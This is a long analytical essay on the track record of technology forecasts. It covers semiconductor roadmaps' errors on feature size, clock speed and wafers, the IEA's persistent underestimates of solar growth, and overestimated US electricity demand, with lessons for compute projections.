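The 1992 roadmap predicted that 250 nm would arrive one year later than it did, 180 nm two years later and 130 nm about three years later. It predicted 180 nm for 2001, but the industry reached 130 nm that year. Feature density grows with the inverse square of feature size, so actual density was (180/130)², or 1.9, times the forecast, a log error of +0.28 over nine years.

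The 1991 plan was more ambitious, and the industry thought it might not be worth the money, but it was more accurate than the more considered 1992 roadmap. Its 0.12-micron target for 2000 was only a year or two too early, while the 1992 roadmap put that size in 2004.

The roadmaps mainly underestimated the industry's pace. They assumed a new generation every three years, but from 1995 one arrived every two. Features shrank by about 16% a year from 1995 to 2001, instead of the 11% that a three-year cycle implies. Gargini, in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, describes the same move to a two-year cycle from inside Intel.

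The editors noticed the faster two-year cycle but kept expecting a return to three years. In 1997 they projected that the faster cycle would continue to 130 nm and that the three-year cycle would then resume. When they prepared the 1998 update and the 1999 edition, the industry was at least a year ahead of the 1997 schedule, but they still assumed a three-year cycle from 1999 onwards. For the 2000 update they considered three scenarios and used the "most aggressive", but all three slowed to a three-year cycle after 2001. The 2001 ITRS keeps that assumption through 2016, although its editors thought the two-year cycle might well continue.

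The industry had reasons to expect a slowdown. In 1997 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned of a "100 nm barrier", an unprecedented number of separate technical problems. Later editions of its roadmap marked in red every requirement that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing, and readers called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". In 1999 the editors thought these unsolved problems could stop transistors from shrinking further by 2005. In 2001 they moved the date up to 2003 because the industry was approaching those requirements faster. Manufacturers then solved the problems and kept shrinking transistors.

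Predicted limits on transistor size often assume a fixed value for something engineers can change. A 1990s calculation in the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the shortest workable transistor channel at about 100 nm, assuming an insulating layer 3 nm thick. By 2001 manufacturers had thinned that layer to less than 2 nm, and the 2001 ITRS lists transistor gates of 65 nm for that year.

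### Chips, wafers and light sources: too fast

While features shrank ahead of schedule, almost everything that the roadmaps expected to grow did so less than projected. The 1992 edition projected that logic chips would grow from 250 square millimetres to 1,250 by 2007. Intel's Montecito, an exceptionally large server processor of 2006, measured 596. Lithography machines print one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and that rectangle has stayed below 900 square millimetres, so no single chip can be larger without special measures. Even the H100 is 814. The 2001 edition instead projected that processors would stay at or below 310 square millimetres through 2016.

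In its 1997 roadmap, the Semiconductor Industry Association expected a new processor in 2006 to have 200 million transistors on 520 square millimetres. Intel's Core 2 Duo, released that year, had 291 million on 143. The forecast was too high by a factor of 3.6 for area and too low by a factor of five for density. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast transistor count was only a third too low. Someone who checked only that count would have thought the underlying model much more accurate than it was.

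For memory chips, the errors did not cancel. The 1992 edition projected 16-gigabit DRAM chips of 1,000 square millimetres for 2007, but the largest on sale that year held about 2 gigabits. Memory makers kept their chips small to get as many as possible from each wafer and keep the price per bit down. The 2009 edition projected DRAM chips of less than 60 square millimetres, according to Allan's (2010) summary slides. The 1992 forecast was much closer on bits per wafer, which matter more than bits per chip for projecting total memory supply. Its figures imply 1.6 gigabits per square centimetre in 2007, while the 2001 ITRS projected 2.35.

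Larger wafers are another way to get more chips from a factory. A wafer 450 mm across has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. The 1997 edition projected 450 mm wafers for 2009 and the 2001 edition projected them for 2013, both 12 years ahead. Allan projected pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. Chip makers never adopted 450 mm wafers for volume production, and the leading factories still use 300 mm ones.

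Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is a less simple case. The 1997 roadmap expected that 193 nm deep ultraviolet light, then coming into use, would reach its limits near 100 nm features, which it scheduled for 2006, and that non-optical methods might then become competitive. It listed EUV, X-rays, electron beams and ion beams among the candidates but did not choose between them. Manufacturers first used EUV in volume production around 2019.

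That is an error of about 13 years, but it did not delay the shrinking of chips by that long, because the editors had also underestimated how far the older 193 nm light could be pushed. Engineers used it to reach the 26 nm half-pitch of Intel's 14 nm process by putting water between the lens and the wafer and splitting dense patterns over several exposures. In a similar earlier case, planners in 1987 considered X-rays for 0.35-micron features, and Spencer and Seidel report that the industry did not decide until 1994 to extend its existing ultraviolet lamps to that size instead. A late replacement matters less for output when the existing technology can still be improved.

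### Clock speed: from doubling to 4% a year

The roadmaps' largest clear failure was in forecasting clock speed. A processor does its work in steps, and each clock cycle must last long enough for signals to pass through the slowest step. Designers can therefore raise the clock speed by making transistors switch faster or by dividing the work into more, shorter steps (deeper pipelining).

In the first international editions, through the 2000 update, the model had clock speed doubling with every generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, or about 17% a year, and shorter steps (less logic per clock cycle) contributed another 1.4. Measured in delays of a standard inverter, the simplest logic circuit, the length of a step fell from 32 at 180 nm to between 24 and 26 at 130 nm.

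This could not continue for long, because designers cannot produce a clean clock pulse shorter than six to eight inverter delays, and the circuits that separate one step from the next use up two or three delays themselves. The editors therefore fixed the length of a step at 12 delays from the 90 nm generation onwards. After that, clock speed would increase only as fast as transistor speed.

In slides on the new model, Kahng (2002) presents the result as the maximum frequency of a processor chip. The next table compares the figures in the 2001 ITRS with the rated speeds of Intel's fast desktop processors.

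| Year | 2001 ITRS (GHz) | Intel processor | Rated speed (GHz) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | Pentium 4 | 2.0 | +0.07 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 | −0.02 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | Core 2 Extreme | 3.0 | −0.35 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | Core i7-980X | 3.3 | −0.54 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | Core i7-4770K | 3.5 | −0.74 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | Core i7-6700K | 4.0 | −0.86 |

The clock speed forecast was very accurate for three years. Then Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004, turned to designs with lower clock speeds, and put several processor cores on each chip. Other manufacturers also fell far short of the forecast. Even with expensive cooling, the mainframe processors IBM sold in the mid-2010s ran at about 5 GHz, less than a fifth of the speed the roadmap projected for 2016.

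The roadmap was slow to lower its projections for clock speed. In 2005, after the Pentium 4 had stalled, it still projected growth of 17% a year through 2022. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) cut the rate to 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz, so that speed would rise by at most a quarter with each generation. At that rate, clock speed would reach 9.4 GHz by 2016, more than twice Intel's figure. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) projected about 4% a year, though its editors had also changed how they measured clock speed.

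An older edition, from 1997, had come much closer. In it, the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that by 2012 small local circuits would run at 10 GHz and signals that must cross the whole chip would run at 3 GHz. In 2012, Intel's fast desktop processors ran at about 3.5 GHz. The 3 GHz forecast was nearly right, but the editors were worried about wiring delays, and the actual obstacle was heat.

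The 1997 edition's short-term forecast, however, had been too low. It expected about 1.5 GHz in 2001. The 1999 edition raised this to 2.1 GHz, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching that speed. Recent results by then supported optimism, and the 2001 figures imply roughly 16 GHz for 2012. The later editors had more data than those of 1997, but much of it came from a few years when designers were using up a one-time gain.

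### Dennard scaling, and why heat ended it

For about three decades, smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lowers the voltage in proportion. C falls to 0.7, V² falls to 0.49, and f can rise by a factor of 1.43. Multiplied together, these give 0.49, so each transistor uses about half the power. It also takes up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before, with twice as many transistors running 43% faster.

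The rule depends on lowering the voltage, and that could not continue. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even when it is off. This leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts that designers lower the threshold, and the rate depends on temperature, not transistor size. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and once it is fixed, reducing the supply voltage makes the transistor slower.

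If the voltage stays the same, C falls to 0.7 times its previous value and f rises to 1.43 times, so each transistor uses the same power in half the area. Heat per square millimetre therefore doubles with every generation and is 16 times as high after four. Raising the voltage to get more speed increases the heat further because power depends on the square of the voltage, a problem Naffziger (2006) described in a talk on processor design.

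The roadmaps' voltage forecasts were wrong for the same reason. The 1994 edition gave a lower limit of 0.9 volts. Later editions forecast voltages as low as 0.5 volts in 2012 (the 1997 edition), 0.3 volts in 2014 (the 1999 edition) and 0.4 volts in 2016 (the 2001 ITRS). Desktop processors of the mid-2010s still needed around 1 volt or more at full speed, so the oldest of these forecasts was the most accurate.

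A rough calculation shows that the targets in the 2001 table were already hard to reconcile. Between 2001 and 2016, the number of transistors on a high-performance processor rises 32-fold, clock speed rises 17-fold, feature size (and with it capacitance) falls to 0.17 of its 2001 value, and voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. By the formula above, power would rise about 12-fold if the same share of transistors switched in each cycle, but in the table it rises only 2.2-fold, from 130 to 288 watts. Memory cells, which seldom switch, made up many of the added transistors and could account for some of the gap. Without the projected fall in voltage, the same calculation gives a rise in power of about 90-fold.

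This physics was already known. Dennard and colleagues wrote in the 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold voltage would not scale as they wished. In 1995 Dennard and two co-authors published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained the trade-off between speed and power in detail and suggested that leakage would stay manageable until about 2004. The 2001 ITRS also discusses leakage at length. But until 2007, the editors did not list maximum power among the reasons why clock speed could not keep rising as before. They added it that year, noting that processors had settled at about 120 watts because of the cost of packaging and cooling.

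Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who helped lead the roadmap's design working group, writes that this group set both the maximum clock speed and the total power of a chip, so the problem was not one group failing to tell another. More likely, engineers had learned to expect a way around known limits. Leakage through the transistor's thin insulating layer looked just as threatening in 2001, when the roadmap's editors thought manufacturers might need a new insulating material by about 2005. Companies had been working on one since the mid-1990s, and Intel sold chips with one in 2007. Leakage below the transistor's threshold voltage had been in the literature for longer but had no comparable fix.

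### One document, two very different grades

The 2001 ITRS predicted transistor density very accurately over the same 15 years in which its clock speed predictions failed. It projected that high-performance processors would have 28.5 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre chip from that year and a forerunner of the H100, had about 25 million, a log error of only −0.06. The P100 ran at less than 1.5 GHz and got its computing power from thousands of small units working in parallel.

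The 2001 table's transistor density row was a good basis for projecting computing power, but multiplying density by clock speed would have given a projection too high by a factor of about 20. The same experts had written both rows using the same methods, and by 2001 both quantities had equally long records of growth. Clock speed differed because its growth depended on lower voltages and shorter steps, and engineers could already name the limits of both.

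### Were the figures only targets?

The 2001 ITRS gives some support to the defense that the roadmaps' figures were never meant as predictions. It calls its numbers requirements and asks what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. It warns that it would be "a serious mistake" to read every number as "on the road to sure implementation". It also explains that a red cell can mean either that the industry will eventually reach the value, perhaps late, or that it never will, because someone finds a way to do without it or because progress stops.

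But the same edition opens by saying that it "predicts the main trends" of the industry over 15 years, and a note to its tables describes the dates as current best estimates. The editors wanted the figures to serve both purposes. The colours did not solve this problem, because they had no probabilities attached and did not distinguish values that would be reached late from values that would never be reached.

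The defence is fair as a response to blame, but it is less useful to someone deciding how far to trust the numbers. If beating a target counts as success and missing one counts only as ambition, no outcome can count against the roadmap. A forecaster who borrows a growth rate from a roadmap is using it as a forecast, whatever the committee intended.

The editors also slowed the pace that counted as keeping up with Moore's law, which in 1994 meant doubling every 18 months. The 2001 model has memory chips doubling every two years at first and more slowly later, and processors doubling every three years after 2001. Such adjustments improve forecasts, but they also make it easy to say afterwards that the law held.

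### Did the roadmaps help make themselves true?

The other complication is that a roadmap can change the thing it describes. In a university lecture, *The Technology Roadmap*, Kahng (2010) calls it an "enabling mechanism for Moore's Law" that keeps many industries synchronized. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks (the stencils that carry the pattern), inspection tools and design software. Each is of little use until the others are ready, and their makers must start work years ahead. With a shared target date, each maker knows when the others intend to finish, which makes it safer to invest.

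The roadmap also influenced spending. Spencer and Seidel report that Sematech organised its programmes around it and that the US government used it to help set research priorities. Producing it cost about $1 million a year, a small fraction of the spending it influenced.

Competition then moved the dates earlier. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, leading companies treated the published figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, so much of any edition would be obsolete within two to three years. The editors considered this a measure of success. It would also help explain why the roadmaps' dates for new generations were too late, since companies that knew their rivals' planned dates had a reason to move faster.

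It is hard to say how much of the speed-up the roadmaps caused, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without them. The number of components per chip had been growing exponentially for decades before 1992 without such a roadmap. The shift to a two-year cycle came soon after the first editions, but the 1997 edition attributes it to explosive growth in the chip market, which would have encouraged companies to move faster anyway.

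The limits of coordination are clearer from the roadmaps' failures. Every edition included clock speed, but agreeing on a date could not fix the current leakage that limited it. The obstacle to 450 mm wafers was mostly money. Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for a few customers, who would then need fewer machines. ASML, the main supplier of lithography machines, suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and the plan lapsed. A published date helped when suppliers could expect to earn back the cost of meeting it. A compute projection that relies on such a date today for packaging, memory or EUV machines is safer if companies further up the supply chain have already committed money to the same date.

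## Why did the International Energy Agency keep underestimating solar power?

The semiconductor roadmaps were too slow for some quantities and too fast for others, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) consistently underestimated solar power for about two decades, even though it revised its projections every year. Industrialised countries set up the agency in 1974, after the first oil crisis, and governments and companies use its yearly *World Energy Outlook* to plan policy and investment.

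Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland found that the agency had largely underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar. Their peer-reviewed study, which they summarise in pv magazine, covered the editions from 1993 to 2022. Sven Teske reached the same conclusion in a review of the editions from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS).

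### Projected and actual solar capacity

Solar capacity is the maximum output of the panels, in GW. In the table below, "total" is the capacity in place at the end of a year and "added" is the capacity installed during that year. A log error of +1 means the actual figure was ten times the projection.

| Projection from | Quantity | Projected (GW) | Actual (GW) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Total, 2020 | 18 | over 700 | +1.6 |
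| 2010 | Total, 2017 | 85 | 402 | +0.67 |
| 2010 | Total, 2024 | 180 | about 2,200 | +1.09 |
| Early 2016 | Added, 2017 | about 50 | 99 | +0.30 |
| 2018 | Added, 2025 | 100 at most | 605 | at least +0.78 |
| 2021 | Total, 2030 | 2,550 | about 2,800 by 2025 | at least +0.04 |

The first row is the least certain because it comes from a press article, republished by Energy Bulletin, that gets some later dates wrong. The 2010 edition's figure for 2017 appears in DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The same edition's figure for 2024 comes from the Energy Watch Group, a German-led network that favours renewables. According to pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth*, the group found that the world had reached 180 GW by January 2015, more than nine years early.

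Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) gives the projection from early 2016. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reports that the 2018 edition projected additions starting near 100 GW a year and falling steadily to 90 GW by 2035. The 605 GW for 2025 is the agency's own count, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The 2021 projection, reported in PV Tech's *Solar and wind to dominate new installs*, has four years left, but the world has already passed it.

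The two errors from 2010 differ in size but come from much the same mistake about growth. The world had about 40 GW of solar in 2010. The forecast of 85 GW by 2017 implied growth of 11% a year, but capacity grew 39% a year. If the yearly growth factor is a fifth too low, the total is nearly five times too low after seven years. If it is a sixth too low, the total is twelve times too low after fourteen.

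### A new starting point and the same flat line

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the chart that made this record famous. The chart shows actual yearly solar additions as one steeply rising line. The agency's projections branch off from it, one for each edition, and most are flat or slope downwards. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra says that every edition since 2002 "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

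The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern the same way in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, but it never seemed to change the trend it projected from there.

An assumption of flat yearly additions is easy to overlook on a chart of total solar capacity. If installers add the same number of gigawatts every year, the total keeps rising in a straight line even though the industry that supplies the panels has stopped growing. A compute projection would contain the same assumption if its stock of chips kept rising while yearly shipments stayed at today's level.

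The error also starts small. Installers added 99 GW in 2017 and 605 GW in 2025, growth of about 25% a year. A forecaster who began in 2017 and held additions at 99 GW would have been 20% too low after one year and about 50% too low after three. After eight years, the actual figure would have been six times the forecast. Frequent updates make the growing error hard to see because each edition starts from the newest data. To measure it, a reader has to compare an old edition's long-range forecasts with what was actually installed.

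### Policies that stood still

The agency's central scenario, called New Policies until 2018 and Stated Policies since 2019, includes measures that governments have adopted or firmly planned, but not those they might adopt later. Koomey infers from the results that the agency treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies as they expired nearly doubled projected yearly installations in 2040, and a more ambitious set of climate policies doubled them again. If policy is the only driver, projected yearly installations stay flat when policy is held fixed.

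Koomey finds this inconsistent even if existing policies are assumed to continue. Solar had grown fast for a decade under those policies, so keeping them should have sustained some of the growth.

Part of the error came from policies that governments adopted after the forecasts were made. When the agency raised its solar forecast in 2017, it cited policy changes in China as well as falling costs. The agency's other scenarios help to show how much of the error policy explains. If the only problem were that the forecasts assumed no new policies, the scenarios in which governments pursue ambitious climate goals should have been about right or too high.

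CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014) found that the agency's main climate scenario had tracked actual wind power much better than its central scenario, and solar to a lesser extent. But Pielke points out in *Hits and Misses* that solar later outgrew the climate scenarios too. In the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario, which works backwards from limiting warming to 1.5°C, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. By Lopez and colleagues' figures, additions had already reached 593 GW in 2024, without the policies that scenario requires. The assumption that policies would not change therefore cannot be the only reason the projections were too low.

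### Old prices and expensive loans

The agency also underestimated solar because its cost figures lagged behind the market. The Energy Watch Group found that by 2015 the solar industry had already reached the investment costs the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015). A model that chooses power plants partly by cost will project too few solar farms if its solar costs are too high.

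A solar farm has no fuel to buy, so most of its cost is upfront, and the interest rate largely determines the price of its electricity. If a developer borrows the full cost and repays it in equal instalments over 25 years, each year's payment is 8.6% of the loan at 7% interest and 6.1% at 3.5%. The lower rate makes the electricity almost 30% cheaper, even though the panels cost the same.

Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that the agency substantially updated its assumptions about financing costs in the 2020 edition, which significantly raised its expectations for renewables. This is the best evidence that a specific input had been holding the projections down, because the agency itself changed the input and published the new result.

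### The experience curve

Correcting the costs once would not have been enough, because solar gets cheaper as the world makes more of it. Engineers and economists describe this with an experience curve:

C = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, C is the cost of one unit, and x₀ and C₀ are their starting values. Each time x doubles, C falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Koomey puts the learning rate for solar panels at 20% to 25%, so b is between 0.32 and 0.42.

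Suppose the world starts with 400 GW, as it did at the end of 2017, and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years. Total capacity, which is close to the total ever made because few panels have been retired, reaches 2,400 GW. That is six times the starting amount, or 2.6 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls to 0.8^2.6, or 56% of its starting level. At 25%, it falls to 47%. The agency's forecast of constant annual additions therefore implied that solar panels would become about half as expensive over two decades while annual demand stayed flat. Koomey calls this "a real inconsistency".

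The feedback also makes errors grow. At a learning rate of 20%, expansion from 40 GW to 85 GW lowers the cost by 22%, while the actual expansion to 402 GW implies a fall of 52%. A forecaster who projects too little expansion will also project costs that are too high, and those costs will seem to justify the low projection.

The experience curve has limits as a forecasting tool. It describes a pattern in past data, and because cumulative production grew as time passed, it is hard to tell how much of the fall in cost came from production itself and how much came from other changes over the same period. The curve covers the cost of panels but not the cost of land, labour and grid connections. It also doesn't predict how many more panels people will buy at a lower price.

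Outsiders cannot be sure how the agency's model handled learning because, as Hoekstra complains in pv magazine USA, they cannot see how it works. A model with no feedback from deployment to cost would be expected to produce the flat additions, but weak feedback combined with other limits could produce them too.

### Limits inside the model

Koomey suggests that the model may have capped the share of electricity that wind and solar could supply, to represent the difficulty of running a grid on power that varies with the weather. This is a guess, but a study by Koomey and colleagues, first issued in 1999, found three levels of such caps in the US government's main energy model. The caps blocked the growth of wind power even when the researchers added a high carbon tax. Koomey thinks such caps usually reflect how little modellers understand about renewables. But it is unclear why a cap would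 begin to limit growth in the first year of every projection, when real growth had not yet slowed.

An investigation by Lopez and colleagues suggests that the agency's model includes large grid batteries but leaves out home batteries and the option of drawing power from parked electric cars. It also makes little use of surplus solar power to produce hydrogen-based fuels. The model therefore has fewer ways to store or use electricity at midday, which makes solar panels less worth building.

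In these critics' own model, the world has 63.4 terawatts (TW, or thousands of GW) of solar by 2050, compared with 15.5 TW in the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario. The agency's projections have been too low so far, but that doesn't prove that a figure about four times as high is right for 2050.

### Right about total demand, too high on nuclear and carbon capture

The agency has projected some other things better than solar. Lopez and colleagues found that its projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, although forecasters have often done worse with electricity demand. According to Energy Monitor, Teske objects to the agency's scenarios but not to its statistics. Epoch AI uses the agency's figure for past electricity use in data centres, which is therefore safer to use than one of its projections would be.

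The agency could be wrong about solar by almost a factor of five with little effect on its figure for total energy, because solar was a small part of the total. In 2017 the world had 317 GW more solar capacity than the 2010 edition had implied. Panels produce the equivalent of only about 1,000 to 1,100 hours of full output a year, so this extra capacity supplied a little over 1% of the world's electricity.

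The agency was optimistic about other technologies, so it would also be a mistake to attribute its low solar figures to caution. The 2010 edition projected 470 GW of nuclear power by the end of 2017. The actual figure, excluding reactors in long-term shutdown, was 353 GW, a log error of −0.12. Some of the gap is due to the 2011 Fukushima accident, which nobody could have included in a 2010 projection. But Pielke shows that the agency kept projecting rapid growth in nuclear power in later climate scenarios.

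Teske's review finds the same optimism about fossil fuels and about carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and burying it). Teske told Energy Monitor that nobody had built a commercially viable carbon capture project in the decade to 2020, while wind and solar capacity had almost tripled. Companies did open some large plants, but with public money. The agency was also slow to include new renewables, leaving offshore wind out of its projections until offshore farms were already supplying significant amounts of electricity.

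Critics disagree about why the agency kept underestimating solar power. Teske sees a consistent bias towards futures that disturb the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. He also told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, told DW that the agency serves the governments that oversee it and their commitment to fossil fuels. These accusations come from advocates of renewables, and the errors alone cannot prove a motive.

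A less political explanation fits most of the same cases. Factories make solar panels by the million, so manufacturers can learn and expand quickly. Nuclear reactors and carbon capture plants are large individual projects that often run late. The agency seems to have underestimated mass-produced technologies and overestimated large projects. This explanation fits fossil fuels less well, and the agency's errors there have gone in both directions. In 2024 it raised its projection of coal power in 2030 by nearly 900 terawatt-hours because it expected higher electricity demand.

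### Scenarios that readers use as forecasts

The agency's standard reply is that it never made a forecast. IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* answers "None of them" to the question of which scenario predicts the future, and adds that the publication "is not, and has never been, a forecast". The agency says it explores the consequences of different choices to help governments make them. A projection based on existing policy can help a government see what will happen if it does nothing more.

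Hoekstra objects that this makes the projections impossible to criticise, because the agency can attribute any error to policies that changed. Policy changes could explain the whole record only if governments had introduced large unplanned subsidies every year, and Hoekstra says they did not always do so. The agency has also invited people to rely on its figures by describing the *World Energy Outlook* as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections".

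Readers on all sides treat the scenarios as forecasts. After the 2025 edition, many people asked which scenario was the most likely future, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. Carbon Brief's article on that edition, *IEA*, reports that US critics of the agency called the Stated Policies scenario "disconnected from reality" and business as usual the "likely scenario". A planner who has to decide how many power lines to build needs one expected figure, or a range with probabilities, and will use the closest available substitute.

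The agency's defence can excuse a low projection in any single edition, but it is much less convincing for twenty years of low projections. Policies can turn out weaker than planned as well as stronger, so a fair set of policy scenarios should sometimes have produced projections that were too high.

The agency also publishes short-range figures that it does call forecasts, and these were too low as well. In May 2021 it raised its forecast of that year's growth in renewables to nearly 40% above its forecast from a year earlier. It had expected the pandemic to slow construction for longer than it did. Its new figures for wind and solar were higher than the optimistic "accelerated case" it had published six months earlier. One reason was that more Chinese projects were going ahead without subsidies than the agency had expected, so unforeseeable policies are a poor explanation for the low forecasts.

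### Have the editions of the 2020s improved?

The agency's figures for solar are now far higher. In 2015, its central scenario had 1,405 GW of solar in 2050, a total the world passed in 2023. In the 2024 edition, the figure for 2050 was more than 16,000 GW (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). That was about 30% above the previous year's figure.

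But higher forecasts are not enough to show that the method has improved. The 2021 edition came after the agency updated its financing costs, yet the world passed that edition's 2030 total in 2025. If installers keep adding 600 GW a year, the world will have about 5,800 GW in 2030, and the 2021 edition will have been too low by a factor of 2.3 over nine years (a log error of +0.36). That would still be much more accurate than the 2010 edition, which was too low by a factor of almost five over seven years.

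The agency no longer only raises its forecasts. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* reported that in 2025 the agency cut its forecast of US solar growth to 2030 by almost 40%, or about 140 GW, after US policy changes, and lowered its figure for Chinese renewables by 5%. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, the agency expected the world to add almost 600 GW of solar in 2025. The actual figure was 605 GW, but the forecast was easy because the year was nearly over. The agency also expected additions to fall to a little over 500 GW in 2026.

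The agency still projects flat annual solar additions in one of its longer-term scenarios. It revived this scenario, which is limited to policies already in force, in 2025 after pressure from the United States. Solar additions in the scenario stall at about 540 GW a year until 2035, mainly because of difficulty fitting more solar into electricity grids, pv magazine reported. But in the Stated Policies scenario of the same edition, renewables keep expanding rapidly worldwide, according to TaiyangNews.

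The main scenarios changed little in the latest *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026 (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). Earlier that month, the agency published a separate forecast of 3.6 TW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, almost exactly what installers added in 2025. Critics think the agency is still underestimating solar, and *Chart of the Day* (Hannam, 2026) presents a new book on its consistent underestimates.

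The data support the agency's flat forecast better this time. Additions grew about 12% in 2025 if the 2024 total was about 540 GW, as the agency counted, but only 2% if it was 593 GW, as Lopez and colleagues report. Either figure is far below the average of 25% a year since 2017. Additions have to level off at some point, and they may be doing so now. But the agency has projected this in edition after edition since 2002, so its forecast adds little to the evidence from the 2025 slowdown.

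## Why have forecasts of electricity demand so often been too high?

While the IEA was underestimating solar power, forecasters in the United States were overestimating how much electricity people would use. AI analysts use projections of electricity demand, which utilities call load forecasts, to estimate how much power data centres can get. For example, Epoch AI based its figure of 30 GW for AI in the United States in 2030 largely on forecasts of data centre demand from utilities, banks and researchers.

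### The NERC fan

US electricity use grew about 7% a year until 1973, doubling every ten years, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. From 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which the utilities had set up to prevent blackouts, published their combined forecasts every year. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that these forecasts were too high and that the projected growth rate fell every year. On a chart, the forecasts look like the ribs of a fan, each one below the last.

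The next table compares some of the ten-year forecasts listed by NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, with the growth of US electricity sales over the following ten years.

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Log error after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 2.3% | −0.14 |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 2.6% | −0.06 |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.00 |
| 1987 | 2.1% | 2.5% | +0.02 |
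| 1992 | 2.0% | 2.3% | +0.01 |

The 1977 forecast of 5.7% annual growth implied that demand would rise 74% by 1987. Sales rose 26%, so the forecast was 38% too high. But the 1983 forecast was almost exactly right, and the later ones were slightly too low. *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) reports that utilities raised their forecasts only cautiously when demand began to exceed them after 1987.

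In 1985, utilities forecast that electricity sales would grow 2.2% a year, and sales then grew 2.6% a year. Someone who had noticed that earlier forecasts were too high and took another percentage point off this one would have made it less accurate.

Like American forecasters, French official planners assumed that electricity demand would double every decade. Their projection for 1985 was about a third too high, according to Global Chance, a French association of energy experts.

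### Extending growth through a price rise

Electricity prices had fallen for decades, which encouraged people to use more of it. In the 1970s, fuel and new power stations became much more expensive, and electricity prices rose. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983 by the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, gives two likely reasons why they were too high: the economy grew more slowly than utilities expected, and utilities either thought the higher prices would not last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them.

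A simple demand model shows how much the response matters:

D = k × Y^a × P^(−e)

D is electricity demand, Y is the size of the economy, P is the price adjusted for inflation, and k is a constant. The exponents a and e are elasticities, which give the approximate percentage change in demand for a 1% change in Y or P. Suppose the price rises 50% and the economy stays the same size. Demand falls 8% if e is 0.2 and 28% if e is 0.8.

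Both values could describe the same customers at different times. In the first year a household can turn off some lights, but over ten years it can replace its refrigerator and insulate its walls. A forecaster who looks only at the first year will conclude that price hardly affects demand.

Utilities built power stations to match the forecasts. From 1973 to 1982, peak demand grew 21%, from 344 to 415 GW, while generating capacity grew 48%, from 440 to 650 GW. *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) put the 1982 reserve margin, the excess of capacity over peak demand, at 57%. The rule of thumb was 20%, which would have required about 500 GW. Some old plants could no longer run at full power, but the margin was still 39% after excluding capacity that was unavailable at the peak. Kaufman and colleagues advised utilities to rely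 less on load forecasts and build smaller plants that they could finish quickly, accepting a higher cost per unit as a kind of insurance.

### The US government's record since 1994

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency unconnected with the IEA, publishes long-range projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the main projection in each edition since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. The comparison for electricity generation by fuel starts with the 2007 edition.

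| Quantity | Average size of error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
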